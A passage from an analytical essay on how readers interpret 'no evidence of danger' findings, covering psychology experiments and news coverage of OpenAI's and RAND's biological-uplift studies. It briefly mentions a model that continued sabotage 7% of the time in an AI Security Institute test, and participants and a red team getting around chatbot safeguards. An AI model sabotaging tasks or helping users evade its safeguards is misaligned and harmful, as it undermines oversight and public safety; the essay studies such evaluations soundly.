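Almost a third of respondents did not accept the asthma drug as safe, even though its passage met both conditions, but they may not have thought it dangerous. People could tick "don't know", yet Cummings's figures for accepting and rejecting add up to 100%, so her figures for rejecting probably include people who were unsure. One woman wrote that the statement about scrapie "leaves me with doubt, therefore, I don't know". A man wrote that the food additive's 40-year record of use "suggests safety, but doesn't constitute proof of it".

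Cummings thinks that some of these people hold knowledge to an impossibly high standard, and compares them with philosophers who reject every argument from ignorance. But the man's comment seems reasonable, because he thinks the additive is probably safe and the questionnaire has no box for that. On a scale from 0 to 10, like the one Hahn and colleagues used, he might have chosen a 7.

She also noticed that weaknesses in the evidence counted for more than strengths. When the scientist hadn't read the research, people became stricter about everything else and began to doubt whether decades of tests on the additive were enough. She suggests that double negatives partly explain this. People find it harder to reach a conclusion like "it is not unsafe" than a plain negative one. In experiments she cites, about 75% of people draw a certain kind of logical inference in its ordinary form, but 40%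 to 50% do when they must cancel out two negatives.

Her own results make this an unlikely explanation for the sharp drop below the table's top row. The asthma drug passage also contains a double negative ("no evidence" that the drug is "unsafe"), yet 68.4% accepted its conclusion, only slightly fewer than the 71.4% for the scrapie statement, which has no double negative. A simpler explanation is that people recognised that a search with one serious weakness is a poor search.

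Participants could give the expected answer without weighing the evidence. One university-educated woman accepted that the asthma drug was safe because a "double negative indicates a positive". Cummings takes this as a sign that people use the logical features of the argument. But the same rule would have led her to accept a drug tested on three people. It is unclear from the percentages how many others reasoned as she did.

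### The dog that did not bark

The usual worry about "no evidence" statements is that they reassure people too much. Psychologists have also found that people tend to give too little weight to absent signs, which should have the opposite effect. The standard illustration is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog fails to bark at an intruder, and only Holmes sees that this is a clue.

Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, tested this on 126 students in Milan with problems about two decks of 100 cards. Each card had a few letters or none, and a table showed how common each letter was in each deck. The experimenters told the students which letters were and were not on an imaginary card, drawn at random from one of the decks, and asked which deck it had probably come from. An absent letter can be as good a clue as a present one. For example,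 if 60 cards in the first deck have a B and 90 in the second do, a card without a B is four times as likely to come from the first (40 cards against 10).

In all 18 problems, the letters on the card pointed to one deck and the missing letters to another. The researchers made the two sets of clues about equally informative on average, so a student who weighed them properly would have had no general preference for either. When the letters on the card pointed to the right deck, students chose it about 65% of the time. When the missing letters pointed to the right deck, students chose it only about 28% of the time, and chose the deck suggested by the visible letters about 57% of the time.

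Changing how the table presented the figures made no clear difference. One group of 42 students saw how many cards had each letter, another saw how many lacked it, and a third saw both. Even the students who saw only how many cards lacked each letter mostly followed the letters that were present. Stronger evidence from the present letters made students more likely to choose the deck those letters favoured, but stronger evidence from the missing letters had no such effect.

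Cherubini and colleagues found only one earlier direct test of the idea, a 1981 study of physicians with real patients, and it did not show that doctors underrate absent symptoms. The researchers who ran it were cautious about this result, because the absence of one symptom may have regularly coincided with the presence of another that the doctors did notice. Still, the study leaves open whether the effect is as strong outside card problems, especially among people who know their subject.

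A clean result on a safety test means the test found no sign of danger. If people treat that absence as the students treated missing letters, the result will reassure them too little, particularly when the same report contains something alarming. For instance, readers of the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage results may well remember the model that continued sabotage 7% of the time and give too little weight to the clean result on unprompted sabotage.

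The same habit could also make readers too confident. A system card may omit a description of the elicitation or the fact that nobody ran a laboratory trial, and a reader who pays little attention to what is absent will probably not notice. Cherubini and colleagues told their students exactly which letters were missing, and the students still underrated them. A reader of a system card usually has to work out what the developer has left out. No study here has tested this with safety reports, so we can only guess which of the two effects would be larger.

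### Bad reasoning or missing information

Readers might take "no evidence of danger" to mean "no danger" because they reason poorly about missing evidence and treat any search that finds nothing as proof of safety. Another possible explanation is that they reason fairly well, but the reports leave out information they need to reach the right conclusion.

Cummings describes the step from "no evidence" to "no harm" as "almost automatic", and thinks that health officials have relied on this to calm a trusting public. Her main evidence is that many people were dismayed in 1996 to learn that BSE had infected humans. Yet most people in her survey rejected that inference whenever the passage described a flaw in the record or the search. She concludes that officials underestimate the public's ability to judge evidence, and too often issue advice without the background they based it on.

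These positions are compatible, because she gave the survey's respondents information that people rarely have. Her passages described how long researchers had studied the problem, how many people had taken part and whether the speaker had read the research. Headlines and one-line summaries in system cards seldom include any of this. No group in her survey read only the "no evidence" sentence, so her results don't show how people respond to it on its own.

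Probably no one could reliably interpret a bare statement that there is "no evidence" of something. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* discusses the World Health Organization's April 2020 statement that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. This could mean that scientists had looked for such protection and failed to find it, in which case there probably was none. It could also mean that they had not looked yet, in which case the statement was no reason to doubt that people were protected. Better reasoning would not help a reader choose between these interpretations, because the statement left out whether scientists had looked.

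On the whole, the experiments favour the second explanation. People were much less convinced when they learned that a source was poor or a search limited, which wouldn't happen if they treated every failed search as proof. There is also narrower evidence of bad reasoning. The card problems show a strong bias, though it would often make people too cautious, and the comment about the double negative shows that at least one respondent reached a sensible answer through bad reasoning.

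But a developer who supplied the missing details might still not get Cummings's results. Most people have some idea that several thousand patients is a lot for a drug trial, but very few know whether 10 million tokens is a generous budget for a cybersecurity test, or whether seven chemists are enough for an uplift trial. Her respondents also read closely because they expected questions about the text, and they were better educated than the general public. She reports that education made no difference to people's judgments, but her passages were about familiar things such as medicines and food.

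A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could show one group only the sentence "testers found no evidence that the model can help people build a biological weapon," a second group the same sentence with a description of a strong test, and a third group the sentence with a description of a weak test. If the first group were about as reassured as the second, they would be assuming a strong test that nobody had described to them.

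## What the wording suggests beyond what it states

Readers expect people to tell them what they need to know, which gives them an ordinary reason to assume that a test was strong even when nobody has described it. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on this expectation in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". If someone who has run out of milk hears a neighbour say "there's a shop on the corner", they conclude that the shop is open and sells milk, although the neighbour said neither. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a listener reasonably takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal words.

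Listeners can draw implicatures because they assume that speakers know their subject, stay relevant and give enough detail to be useful. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) quotes Grice's rule about detail, the maxim of quantity: "Make your contribution as informative as is required".

### From "did not demonstrate" to "does not give"

A reader who makes these assumptions about the specimen sentence, "the model did not demonstrate meaningful uplift", might reason roughly like this:

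1. The company ran the test, so it knows how good the test was.
2. It put the result in a safety report, so it must think the result bears on safety. A result from a test that could not have detected uplift would not.
3. Readers would need to know about any serious weakness in the test. The company mentioned none, so there probably was none.
4. A good test found no meaningful uplift, so the model probably does not give any.

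The first three steps lead readers to the implicature "we looked properly", and in the fourth they infer from the absence of evidence that there is no danger. The fourth step is sound if the others are, because a negative result from a sensitive test is strong evidence. The third is the most likely to go wrong. A company may leave out a weakness because nobody there noticed it, the card was already very long, or the company preferred not to mention it.

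The maxim of quantity also supports a more cautious reading. If the company knew that the model gives no meaningful uplift, it could have said so. A reader who notices the weaker wording may conclude that the company couldn't support the stronger claim, just as "some of the students passed" usually suggests that not all of them did. Grice's theory therefore supports either reading, depending on whether people compare the specimen sentence with an admission the company might have made ("but our test was too small to tell") or with the stronger claim.

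Cummings quotes a 1980 remark by Schedler that suggests readers will find "no evidence of danger" reassuring. Schedler wrote that readers treat "there is no reason to believe P" as implying, or even as meaning, that they have some reason to think P false. Cummings describes this step as moving a "not", from "P is not known to be true" to "P is not true". English speakers often do this harmlessly, as with "I don't think it will rain", which normally means "I think it won't". But moving the "not" in "we have no evidence that the model is dangerous" turns a report of what a search found into a claim that the model is not dangerous. Schedler's remark is an observation about language, and Cummings cites no experiment to support it.

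Her historical evidence, the public's dismay in 1996 at learning that BSE had infected humans, has another possible explanation. In a passage she quotes, the public inquiry into BSE found that officials kept repeating both the "no evidence" sentence and "It is safe to eat beef". Some of the people who were dismayed may have believed the second statement rather than inferred safety from the first.

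### What the writer is in a position to know

Psychologists have tested the assumption that the speaker is informed, though with sentences about "some" and "all" instead of "no evidence". In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) gave short stories to 50 people recruited online. In one story, Laura receives three letters at work, where letters almost always contain checks. She says on the phone how many of the letters she has looked at and that "some of the letters have checks inside". Participants then divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks.

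When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much more on two than on three, so they took "some" to mean "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, they no longer favoured two over three. They had stopped taking "some" to mean "not all" because they knew she hadn't seen everything. In a second experiment, with numbers in place of "some", people adjusted to exactly how much the speaker had seen.

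*Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* reports that people make such adjustments immediately, as they read. "Some squirrels hibernate" can imply that not all do, or only that the speaker doesn't know whether all do. The second resembles the cautious reading of the specimen sentence, that the company used the weaker wording because it didn't know enough to use the stronger. *Four-year-olds incorporate speaker knowledge into pragmatic inferences* (2020) reports that even young children take into account what a speaker knows.

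If "no evidence" works in the same way, stating how little a company tested should weaken the impression that it looked properly. But not everyone in the letters experiment accepted Laura's account of what she knew. After hearing that she had looked at two of the three letters, people still bet an average of about $35 out of $100 that she knew exactly how many had checks. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's main result excludes answers from people who were not fairly confident that she lacked full knowledge. Some readers of a system card may likewise believe that the company knows more about its model than it admits.

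### When an omission becomes evidence

The third step, from "they mentioned no weakness" to "there was none", treats silence as evidence. Harris and colleagues studied a case in which silence instead suggests a weakness. They showed 95 Cardiff undergraduates a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at university, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. Some then read a reference that said only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart".

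*James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) describes the faint praise effect as an implicit argument from ignorance. A compliment about James's punctuality lowered students' ratings of him when it came from the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his course, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. In a third group, who first read the teacher's warm praise of James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised his ratings further. The students were apparently reacting to what the teacher had left out, and one explained that "He left out lots of information about his ability."

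Their Bayesian account allows for three possible pieces of evidence: the teacher writes that James is good at maths, writes that he isn't, or writes nothing about it. Silence gets a likelihood ratio like any other result:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if James is good at maths / chance of silence if he is not)

If a teacher would almost certainly mention that a student was good at maths, silence counts against the student. The probability of silence if he is good at maths, divided by its probability if he isn't, is then well below 1. A tutor who knows nothing about his maths would be silent either way, so the ratio is close to 1.

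The students' own estimates fit this only partly. Harris and colleagues asked them how probable each kind of reference was, and the ratings calculated from their answers correlated moderately with the ratings they actually gave (r = 0.43). But of the 62 students who gave estimates after reading only the weak reference, 58 thought silence was more likely if James was not a good mathematician. Those 58 must include most of the group who read the tutor's letter, and that group showed no reliable effect. The difference between teacher and tutor was also significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass.

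The same formula can produce the reassuring reading of a safety report. Suppose a system card gives no information about the quality of a test, and a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the test was strong. This figure and those below are hypothetical.

| What the reader expects of companies | Chance of silence if the test was strong | Chance of silence if it was weak | Belief that the test was strong, after silence |
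|---|---|---|---|
| They admit weak tests but rarely advertise strong ones | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| They seldom describe their tests at all | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| They advertise strong tests but rarely admit weak ones | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Grice's helpful speaker belongs in the top row and James's maths teacher in the bottom row. A developer that wants to sell its model but will not lie about it probably belongs near the bottom too, so its silence should usually make a reader more doubtful. But lay readers may not react that way, because most people know that a maths reference should mention maths, and few know that a system card should describe elicitation.

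Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found that the reader's expectations do seem to matter. In their game, a contestant could see five sticks between one and nine inches long, and won a reward if a judge decided that their average length was above five inches. The contestant could show the judge only one stick. A six-inch stick is weak evidence that the sticks are long, but a judge may reason that a contestant with a longer one would have shown it. (Other participants saw the mirror image, with a contestant who wanted the judge to decide that the sticks were short.)

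Of the 723 participants, 485 had earlier predicted that contestants would show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence backfired with this group, whose average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other 238 averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence had almost no effect on them. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations but did not create them, so another difference between the two groups could explain the result.

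Weak evidence for a claim can also make people less confident in it when nobody is trying to persuade them. NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* describes a study by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman about the 2010 US elections. People who read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate put the party's chance of winning the House of Representatives at 56.3 out of 100, while people who read nothing put it at 64.8. The researchers attributed this to the endorsement making people concentrate on one minor factor and neglect the others.

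*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that a fully rational observer can lose confidence after seeing weak evidence, if stronger evidence would have been easy to get and people tend to publish only favourable results. By that logic, if a company could easily have run a stronger test, reporting the result of a short quiz might reassure an informed reader less than reporting nothing.

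### "Demonstrate", "meaningful" and their modifiers

"Demonstrate" can refer to an ability or to a performance on one occasion. A learner who fails a driving test has not demonstrated that she can drive, but she may drive well the next morning. The subject of the specimen sentence is "the model", which makes the result sound like a fact about the model. An uplift trial measures people using a model, and they may use it badly. Scientists also write "did not demonstrate" when a difference was not statistically significant, a third meaning that a lay reader is unlikely to think of.

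"Meaningful" implies a standard without stating whose it is. A company that had seen no uplift at all could have left the word out, so an attentive reader may take it as a hint that there was some. Other readers will probably apply their own standard and understand "no help worth worrying about". The company's standard could be quite different. It might be a fivefold improvement, the example Vaccaro and colleagues gave, or count only help to novices.

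"Significant" is even harder to interpret, because it means "important" in ordinary English but roughly "hard to explain by chance" in statistics. Most people would call a doubling of novices' odds of success significant, but in the Active Site laboratory trial, a doubling would have had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance.

Cummings treats the modifiers in "no evidence" statements as information about the search for evidence. "Current" indicates that new evidence may change the answer, while "convincing" and "scientific" restrict what counts as evidence. In 2006 the World Health Organization wrote that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that the weak signals from mobile phone masts cause harm. Someone could still have offered evidence that the organization found unconvincing. In AI reports, "current" can also describe the models rather than the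 evidence. "Current models give no meaningful uplift" might be true for only a few months.

Cummings thinks emphatic phrases such as "no evidence whatever" suggest an especially thorough search. In January 1994, after press coverage of a suspected case in a 15-year-old girl, Britain's Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, announced that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE causes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and "not the slightest evidence" that eating beef or hamburgers does. Those words described how little anyone had found, but diseases like BSE can incubate for decades, so a search in 1994 might have found little even if the danger was real. In October 1995 Calman wrote more carefully that there was "currently no scientific evidence" of a link and that the incubation period made it important to keep watching for cases, though he still added that beef was safe to eat.

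These are interpretations of what the words ought to convey. Cummings's survey varied the quality of the search but not the modifiers, so it cannot show whether readers notice them.

### When a strong denial raises the alarm

Saying that a claim is certain can make people trust it less. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his research into the language of uncertainty, reports that people found a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more believable than the same statement with an assurance that it is certain. Teigen suggests that mentioning certainty implies that somebody has doubted the claim.

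The psychologists Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse found something similar with vaccines, in research summarised by the BPS Research Digest (2012). They asked 115 people to imagine having an eight-month-old child for whom a paediatrician had recommended a vaccine against an invented disease. Participants read claims against vaccination, supposedly from the internet, followed by reassurances. One claim was that having many vaccinations is too much for the immune system. Half of the participants read weak reassurances, such as that there is "only sporadic evidence" for this, and the other half read strong ones, such as that there is "no evidence" for it.

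The people who read the strong versions of the reassurances thought the vaccine was riskier and were less willing to have the child vaccinated. In a second study, with 119 people, this happened when the reassurances came from a pharmaceutical company but not when they came from a government health department. In both studies the effect was stronger among people who favoured complementary medicine.

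The "strong" reassurance in this experiment is the standard "no evidence" sentence, which scientists generally regard as cautious. These readers seem to have taken it as a flat denial. The setting also resembles an AI company's report on its own product, since a firm with something to sell was answering a frightening claim. But the participants had just read several such claims, and someone who opens a system card without having heard warnings might react differently. The samples were fairly small, and *Different vaccination debunking interventions* (2025) still describes the effectiveness of common corrections to vaccine misinformation as unclear.

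The result seems to conflict with the faint praise effect, where a weak claim from an interested source makes people think worse of what it praises. One difference may be whether readers expect the source to be honest. Harris and colleagues' account assumes that the teacher wants to help James but won't lie, so a weak reference shows that the teacher had nothing better to offer. If readers think a drug company would write "no evidence" whatever the truth, they learn nothing from it, whereas a company that writes "only sporadic evidence" concedes something against its own interest. That would explain why the strong denial didn't reassure readers, but not why they saw more risk than the other group did, unless the concession itself reassured that group. Betsch and Sachse suggest that an extreme denial may draw attention to the risk, or provoke sceptical readers into thinking of stronger counterarguments.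 Their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

### Why "cannot rule out" may sound like a warning

"We found no evidence that the model helps novices" and "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices" can both be true of the same test. They probably leave readers with different impressions because of what Teigen calls directionality. Some expressions of probability draw attention to the chance that an event will happen, and others to the chance that it won't, regardless of the probability the speaker has in mind.

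Teigen first showed this with an example of two forecasters. One considered it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other considered it "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A different group learned that the price did reach $20, and two thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. "Possible" had pointed toward the price reaching $20, although it suggested a lower probability.

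In the 1990s Teigen and Wibecke Brun developed a test of a phrase's direction, in which people complete a sentence after the word "because". People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, and "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons against one. Teigen and Brun found that people agree on a phrase's direction even when they are vague about its probability, and that direction affects decisions. People would try a treatment that had "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain".

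*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, repeated the completion test with larger samples, as part of eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants in total. In one, 481 UK residents read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a probability of about 24% and "a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the outcome would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

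The effect on people's concern was less consistent. In an experiment with 802 people, the wording of a warming forecast did not significantly affect their concern. In another, with 873, people were more concerned about a temperature forecast when the wording pointed toward the event. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability".

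These experiments did not test "cannot rule out", so its direction is a guess, but it probably points toward the danger. Someone completing "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices build a weapon, because..." might well write that the model answered the experts' questions correctly. They might also write that the testers had only 15 teams, which is a reason to distrust the test rather than to think the model dangerous. Specialists may read the phrase mainly as a statement about the test's limits.

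Readers of "cannot rule out" may also imagine the worst outcome the phrase allows. Teigen and his colleagues showed people a range of battery lifetimes and asked how long a battery "can" last. People tended to choose extreme values that few batteries reached. If "cannot rule out" works like "can", a reader may think of a completed weapon when the testers meant a modest improvement in novices' success.

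A reader who reads the phrase as a warning may be right, though. Almost no test can rule out a danger completely, so a company could attach the phrase to nearly any negative result. When a company chooses it over "the threshold was not reached", that choice is some evidence that the results worried someone, especially if the company has committed to adding safeguards whenever it uses the phrase.

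## How news reports restate a null safety finding

Many people first learn about an AI safety test from a headline and the paragraph or two below it. The writer had to choose which of the test's conditions to leave out, and readers apply the habits described so far to this shortened account.

This section compares news coverage of four findings. Two come from January 2024 studies of whether chatbots help people research or plan a biological attack, and two date from 2026. The articles are in English and came up in searches for the findings. The selection favors established outlets and headlines that disagreed with each other. Some articles are syndicated copies, whose headlines may differ from the originals. The articles are examples and can't show how often journalists make any particular change.

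### OpenAI's "mild uplift"

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reports an experiment with 100 people. OpenAI believed it was the largest human study so far of AI's effect on access to information about biological threats. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

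Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered the steps from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the work. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

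Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although OpenAI thought this might partly be because language models tend to write long answers. People with GPT-4 were no faster and no more innovative. None of the differences was statistically significant.

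Near the top of the page, OpenAI summarised these results by writing that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and added that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The first statement is easy to misread, because "biological threat creation accuracy" means the accuracy of written answers, and nobody in the study created a biological threat. "At most" is also stronger than the evidence supports. It sets an upper limit on the help GPT-4 gives, but OpenAI acknowledged further down the page that its sample could detect only very large effects.

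The discussion section is less reassuring. In it, OpenAI interpreted the same results to mean that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". A journalist could have led with either sentence and quoted OpenAI accurately.

### Whether the result was really null

The label "not statistically significant" depended on OpenAI's choice to correct for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant, or 50 comparisons in total. If GPT-4 made no difference, 50 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one "significant" result about 92% of the time. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Dividing by 50 would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

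The correction makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more common. With 25 people in each group and a threshold of 0.1%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it is so large that the average GPT-4 user outscores almost nine in ten of the people without it. At the ordinary 5% threshold, outscoring about three in four would be enough. (These figures assume one-sided tests, which OpenAI used, and scores that follow a bell curve.)

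In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that "this difference would be statistically significant" if it had assessed only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in a newsletter that OpenAI should have run that test. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and that OpenAI had an obvious one, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought the company had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

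That objection is persuasive, and OpenAI partly concedes it, noting on its page that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in a safety test a false negative may do far more harm. But some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 were more likely to score at least 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks, and he compared this to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. The same experts did all five tasks, though, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, all five results would tend to favor GPT-4.

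Marcus also highlighted the task of formulating a pathogen, in which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the same five people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. These numbers are too small to show much, even though a fourfold difference sounds alarming. Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test, which would have been a better way to settle the matter than arguing over how to analyze the first study.

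Even if the 0.88-point difference had been statistically significant, that would not have shown that it matters. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### From "mild uplift" to "small chance"

The Verge headlined its story *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) opened by saying that OpenAI saw "only a slight chance" of ChatGPT being used this way. OpenAI had reported a small amount of help, but both outlets described a small probability of help.

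"Mild uplift" and "small chance" describe different risks. "Mild uplift" suggests that a model might give every attacker a little help, whereas "small chance" could mean a 1% chance that it gives one of them a complete and workable plan. OpenAI's experiment measured the average improvement in people's answers and did not estimate the probability that anyone would build a weapon.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* makes the same change and also presents ChatGPT as the one making the weapon, although the subheading more accurately says that ChatGPT makes bioterrorism "a little easier". The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building 'early warning system' for AI biological weapon* adds later in the headline that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", but OpenAI had made no such forecast.

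Other outlets stayed closer to the original. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) named the right model and indicated how much it helped, though "create a bioweapon" still goes beyond what OpenAI tested. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* is more reassuring than the study justifies, but the article quotes OpenAI admitting that the result was not conclusive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* included "at most a mild uplift" in its opening paragraph, along with the comparison to what people can already find online. Silicon Republic (2024) quoted OpenAI at length on its uncertainty about whether the increases were meaningful.

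The articles were mostly better than their headlines. The Verge reported the footnote about total accuracy, told readers to take the company's research "with a grain of salt" and suggested that the study understated GPT-4's advantage. One of its reasons was that GPT-4 has full access to the internet. It could have strengthened this point by citing a limitation OpenAI listed, that the GPT-4 models in the experiment had no browsing or other tools.

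Several articles also introduced mistakes that readers couldn't have spotted. Bloomberg, The Verge, Business Insider and Gizmodo all implied that everyone in the GPT-4 group had the less restricted version, when only the experts did. This error made the students' small gain look more reassuring than it was, because safeguards may have limited what the students could do.

Gizmodo reported the experts' gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale as an "8.8% increase in accuracy", but the percentage increase depends on the average score of the experts without GPT-4. If they had averaged 5, the increase would be 17.6%. The Independent wrote that the improvement "was not necessarily significant enough to be meaningful", which mixes the statistical and everyday senses of "significant" that OpenAI had kept separate.

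*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the most complete account of the method but drew one of the least justified conclusions. It reported the sample, all four average gains and the lack of statistical significance, and it correctly explained which participants had which version of GPT-4. Yet its subtitle reads "Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search", and it concludes that GPT-4 gave people no more information than a web search would. Both claims treat a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there was none. The article also called the finding "a welcome antidote" to the claims of "AI alarmists", so the writer's prior beliefs may have influenced the conclusion.

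An outlet with different expectations could read the same page as a warning. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) said that there "might be some reason for caution after all". The headline's "could" and "maybe" don't convey how small the measured gains were, but they leave open the possibility that the help was real.

OpenAI also simplified its own finding. In a social media post that Silicon Republic reproduced, the company wrote that "current models" had turned out to be "at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse". The post generalized from GPT-4, the model OpenAI had tested, and left out the warning that the result was inconclusive.

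### RAND's five versions of one result

The think tank RAND published its own study six days before OpenAI's page appeared. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe an exercise in which teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. The main comparison involved 12 teams in four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, each a different one. RAND did not name the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023.

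Experts in biology and security judged how feasible each plan was on a scale from 1 to 9, and RAND combined their scores into a measure of "viability". Teams without a model averaged 3.52 and teams with one averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out an effective attack.

Twelve teams were too few to rule out a moderate benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published team scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. On RAND's scale, one point separates a plan with "significant flaws, requiring substantial revisions" from one with "multiple flaws, necessitating additional effort".

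Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their exercise could have produced a null result even if the models were capable of helping. The participants might not have had the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the design of the exercise might have prevented them from developing a workable plan. The researchers also found that one model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web.

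The makeup of the teams seemed to matter more than the models. Three extra teams took part, all with access to a model. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The other team was skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But only four experts judged that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the strong biology in the team's plan to careful reading of scientific papers.

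RAND described the outcome in several ways, and they are not equally cautious:

- The report's key findings include "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans".
- The sentence before that one places the planning of biological attacks "beyond their capability frontier", meaning that of the models.
- RAND's abstract states that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".
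- The title of its press release was "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack".
- Its newsletter, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), told readers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

The first is a result about 12 plans, but the last is a claim about what every existing language model can do for anyone, and RAND sent out that claim the day it announced the study. The abstract is probably the best of the short versions, because readers can at least tell from "measurably" that someone tried to measure the risk and might have missed something. But it also draws a conclusion about the risk of an attack from the quality of written plans.

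DailyAI (2024) mistook the press release's title for the report's. Its headline, "RAND report says LLMs don't increase risk of biological attacks", omitted "meaningfully" and "current", though the opening sentence included both. The article also explained the result by saying that ChatGPT "isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google", shortly after noting that RAND hadn't named the models. To its credit, it reported that RAND had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap.

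Walsh (2024) gave the more careful treatment almost two months later, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He said RAND and OpenAI may both have overstated their conclusions, because RAND had studied only planning and OpenAI only access to information. He explained that the same differences in scores might have been significant with more participants, and described the dispute over OpenAI's correction. He still made a slip, writing that the top-scoring team was adept at interpreting academic literature about the chatbots, when RAND had meant literature on gain-of-function research, which studies how to give viruses and other agents new abilities.

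Some coverage errs toward alarm. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) cite headlines such as Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy", and write that many of them give the impression that AI is putting sophisticated biological weapons within any attacker's reach. Someone who followed the news through 2023 and 2024 would have seen both alarming and reassuring headlines, often about models of the same generation.

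### What happened to "current"

Both studies are too old to be a guide to the models of 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 Fortune reported a very different message from OpenAI in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025). The company then classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as having "High capability in the biological domain". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains that the classification reflected a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background.

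RAND published Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, at the end of December. Its title is nearly the opposite of the 2024 press release's title, but they don't necessarily conflict, because "current" and "contemporary" refer to different generations of models. Readers can't tell from either word which models are meant. Someone who finds the 2024 title through a search engine today could easily take "Current Artificial Intelligence" to mean the AI they are using.

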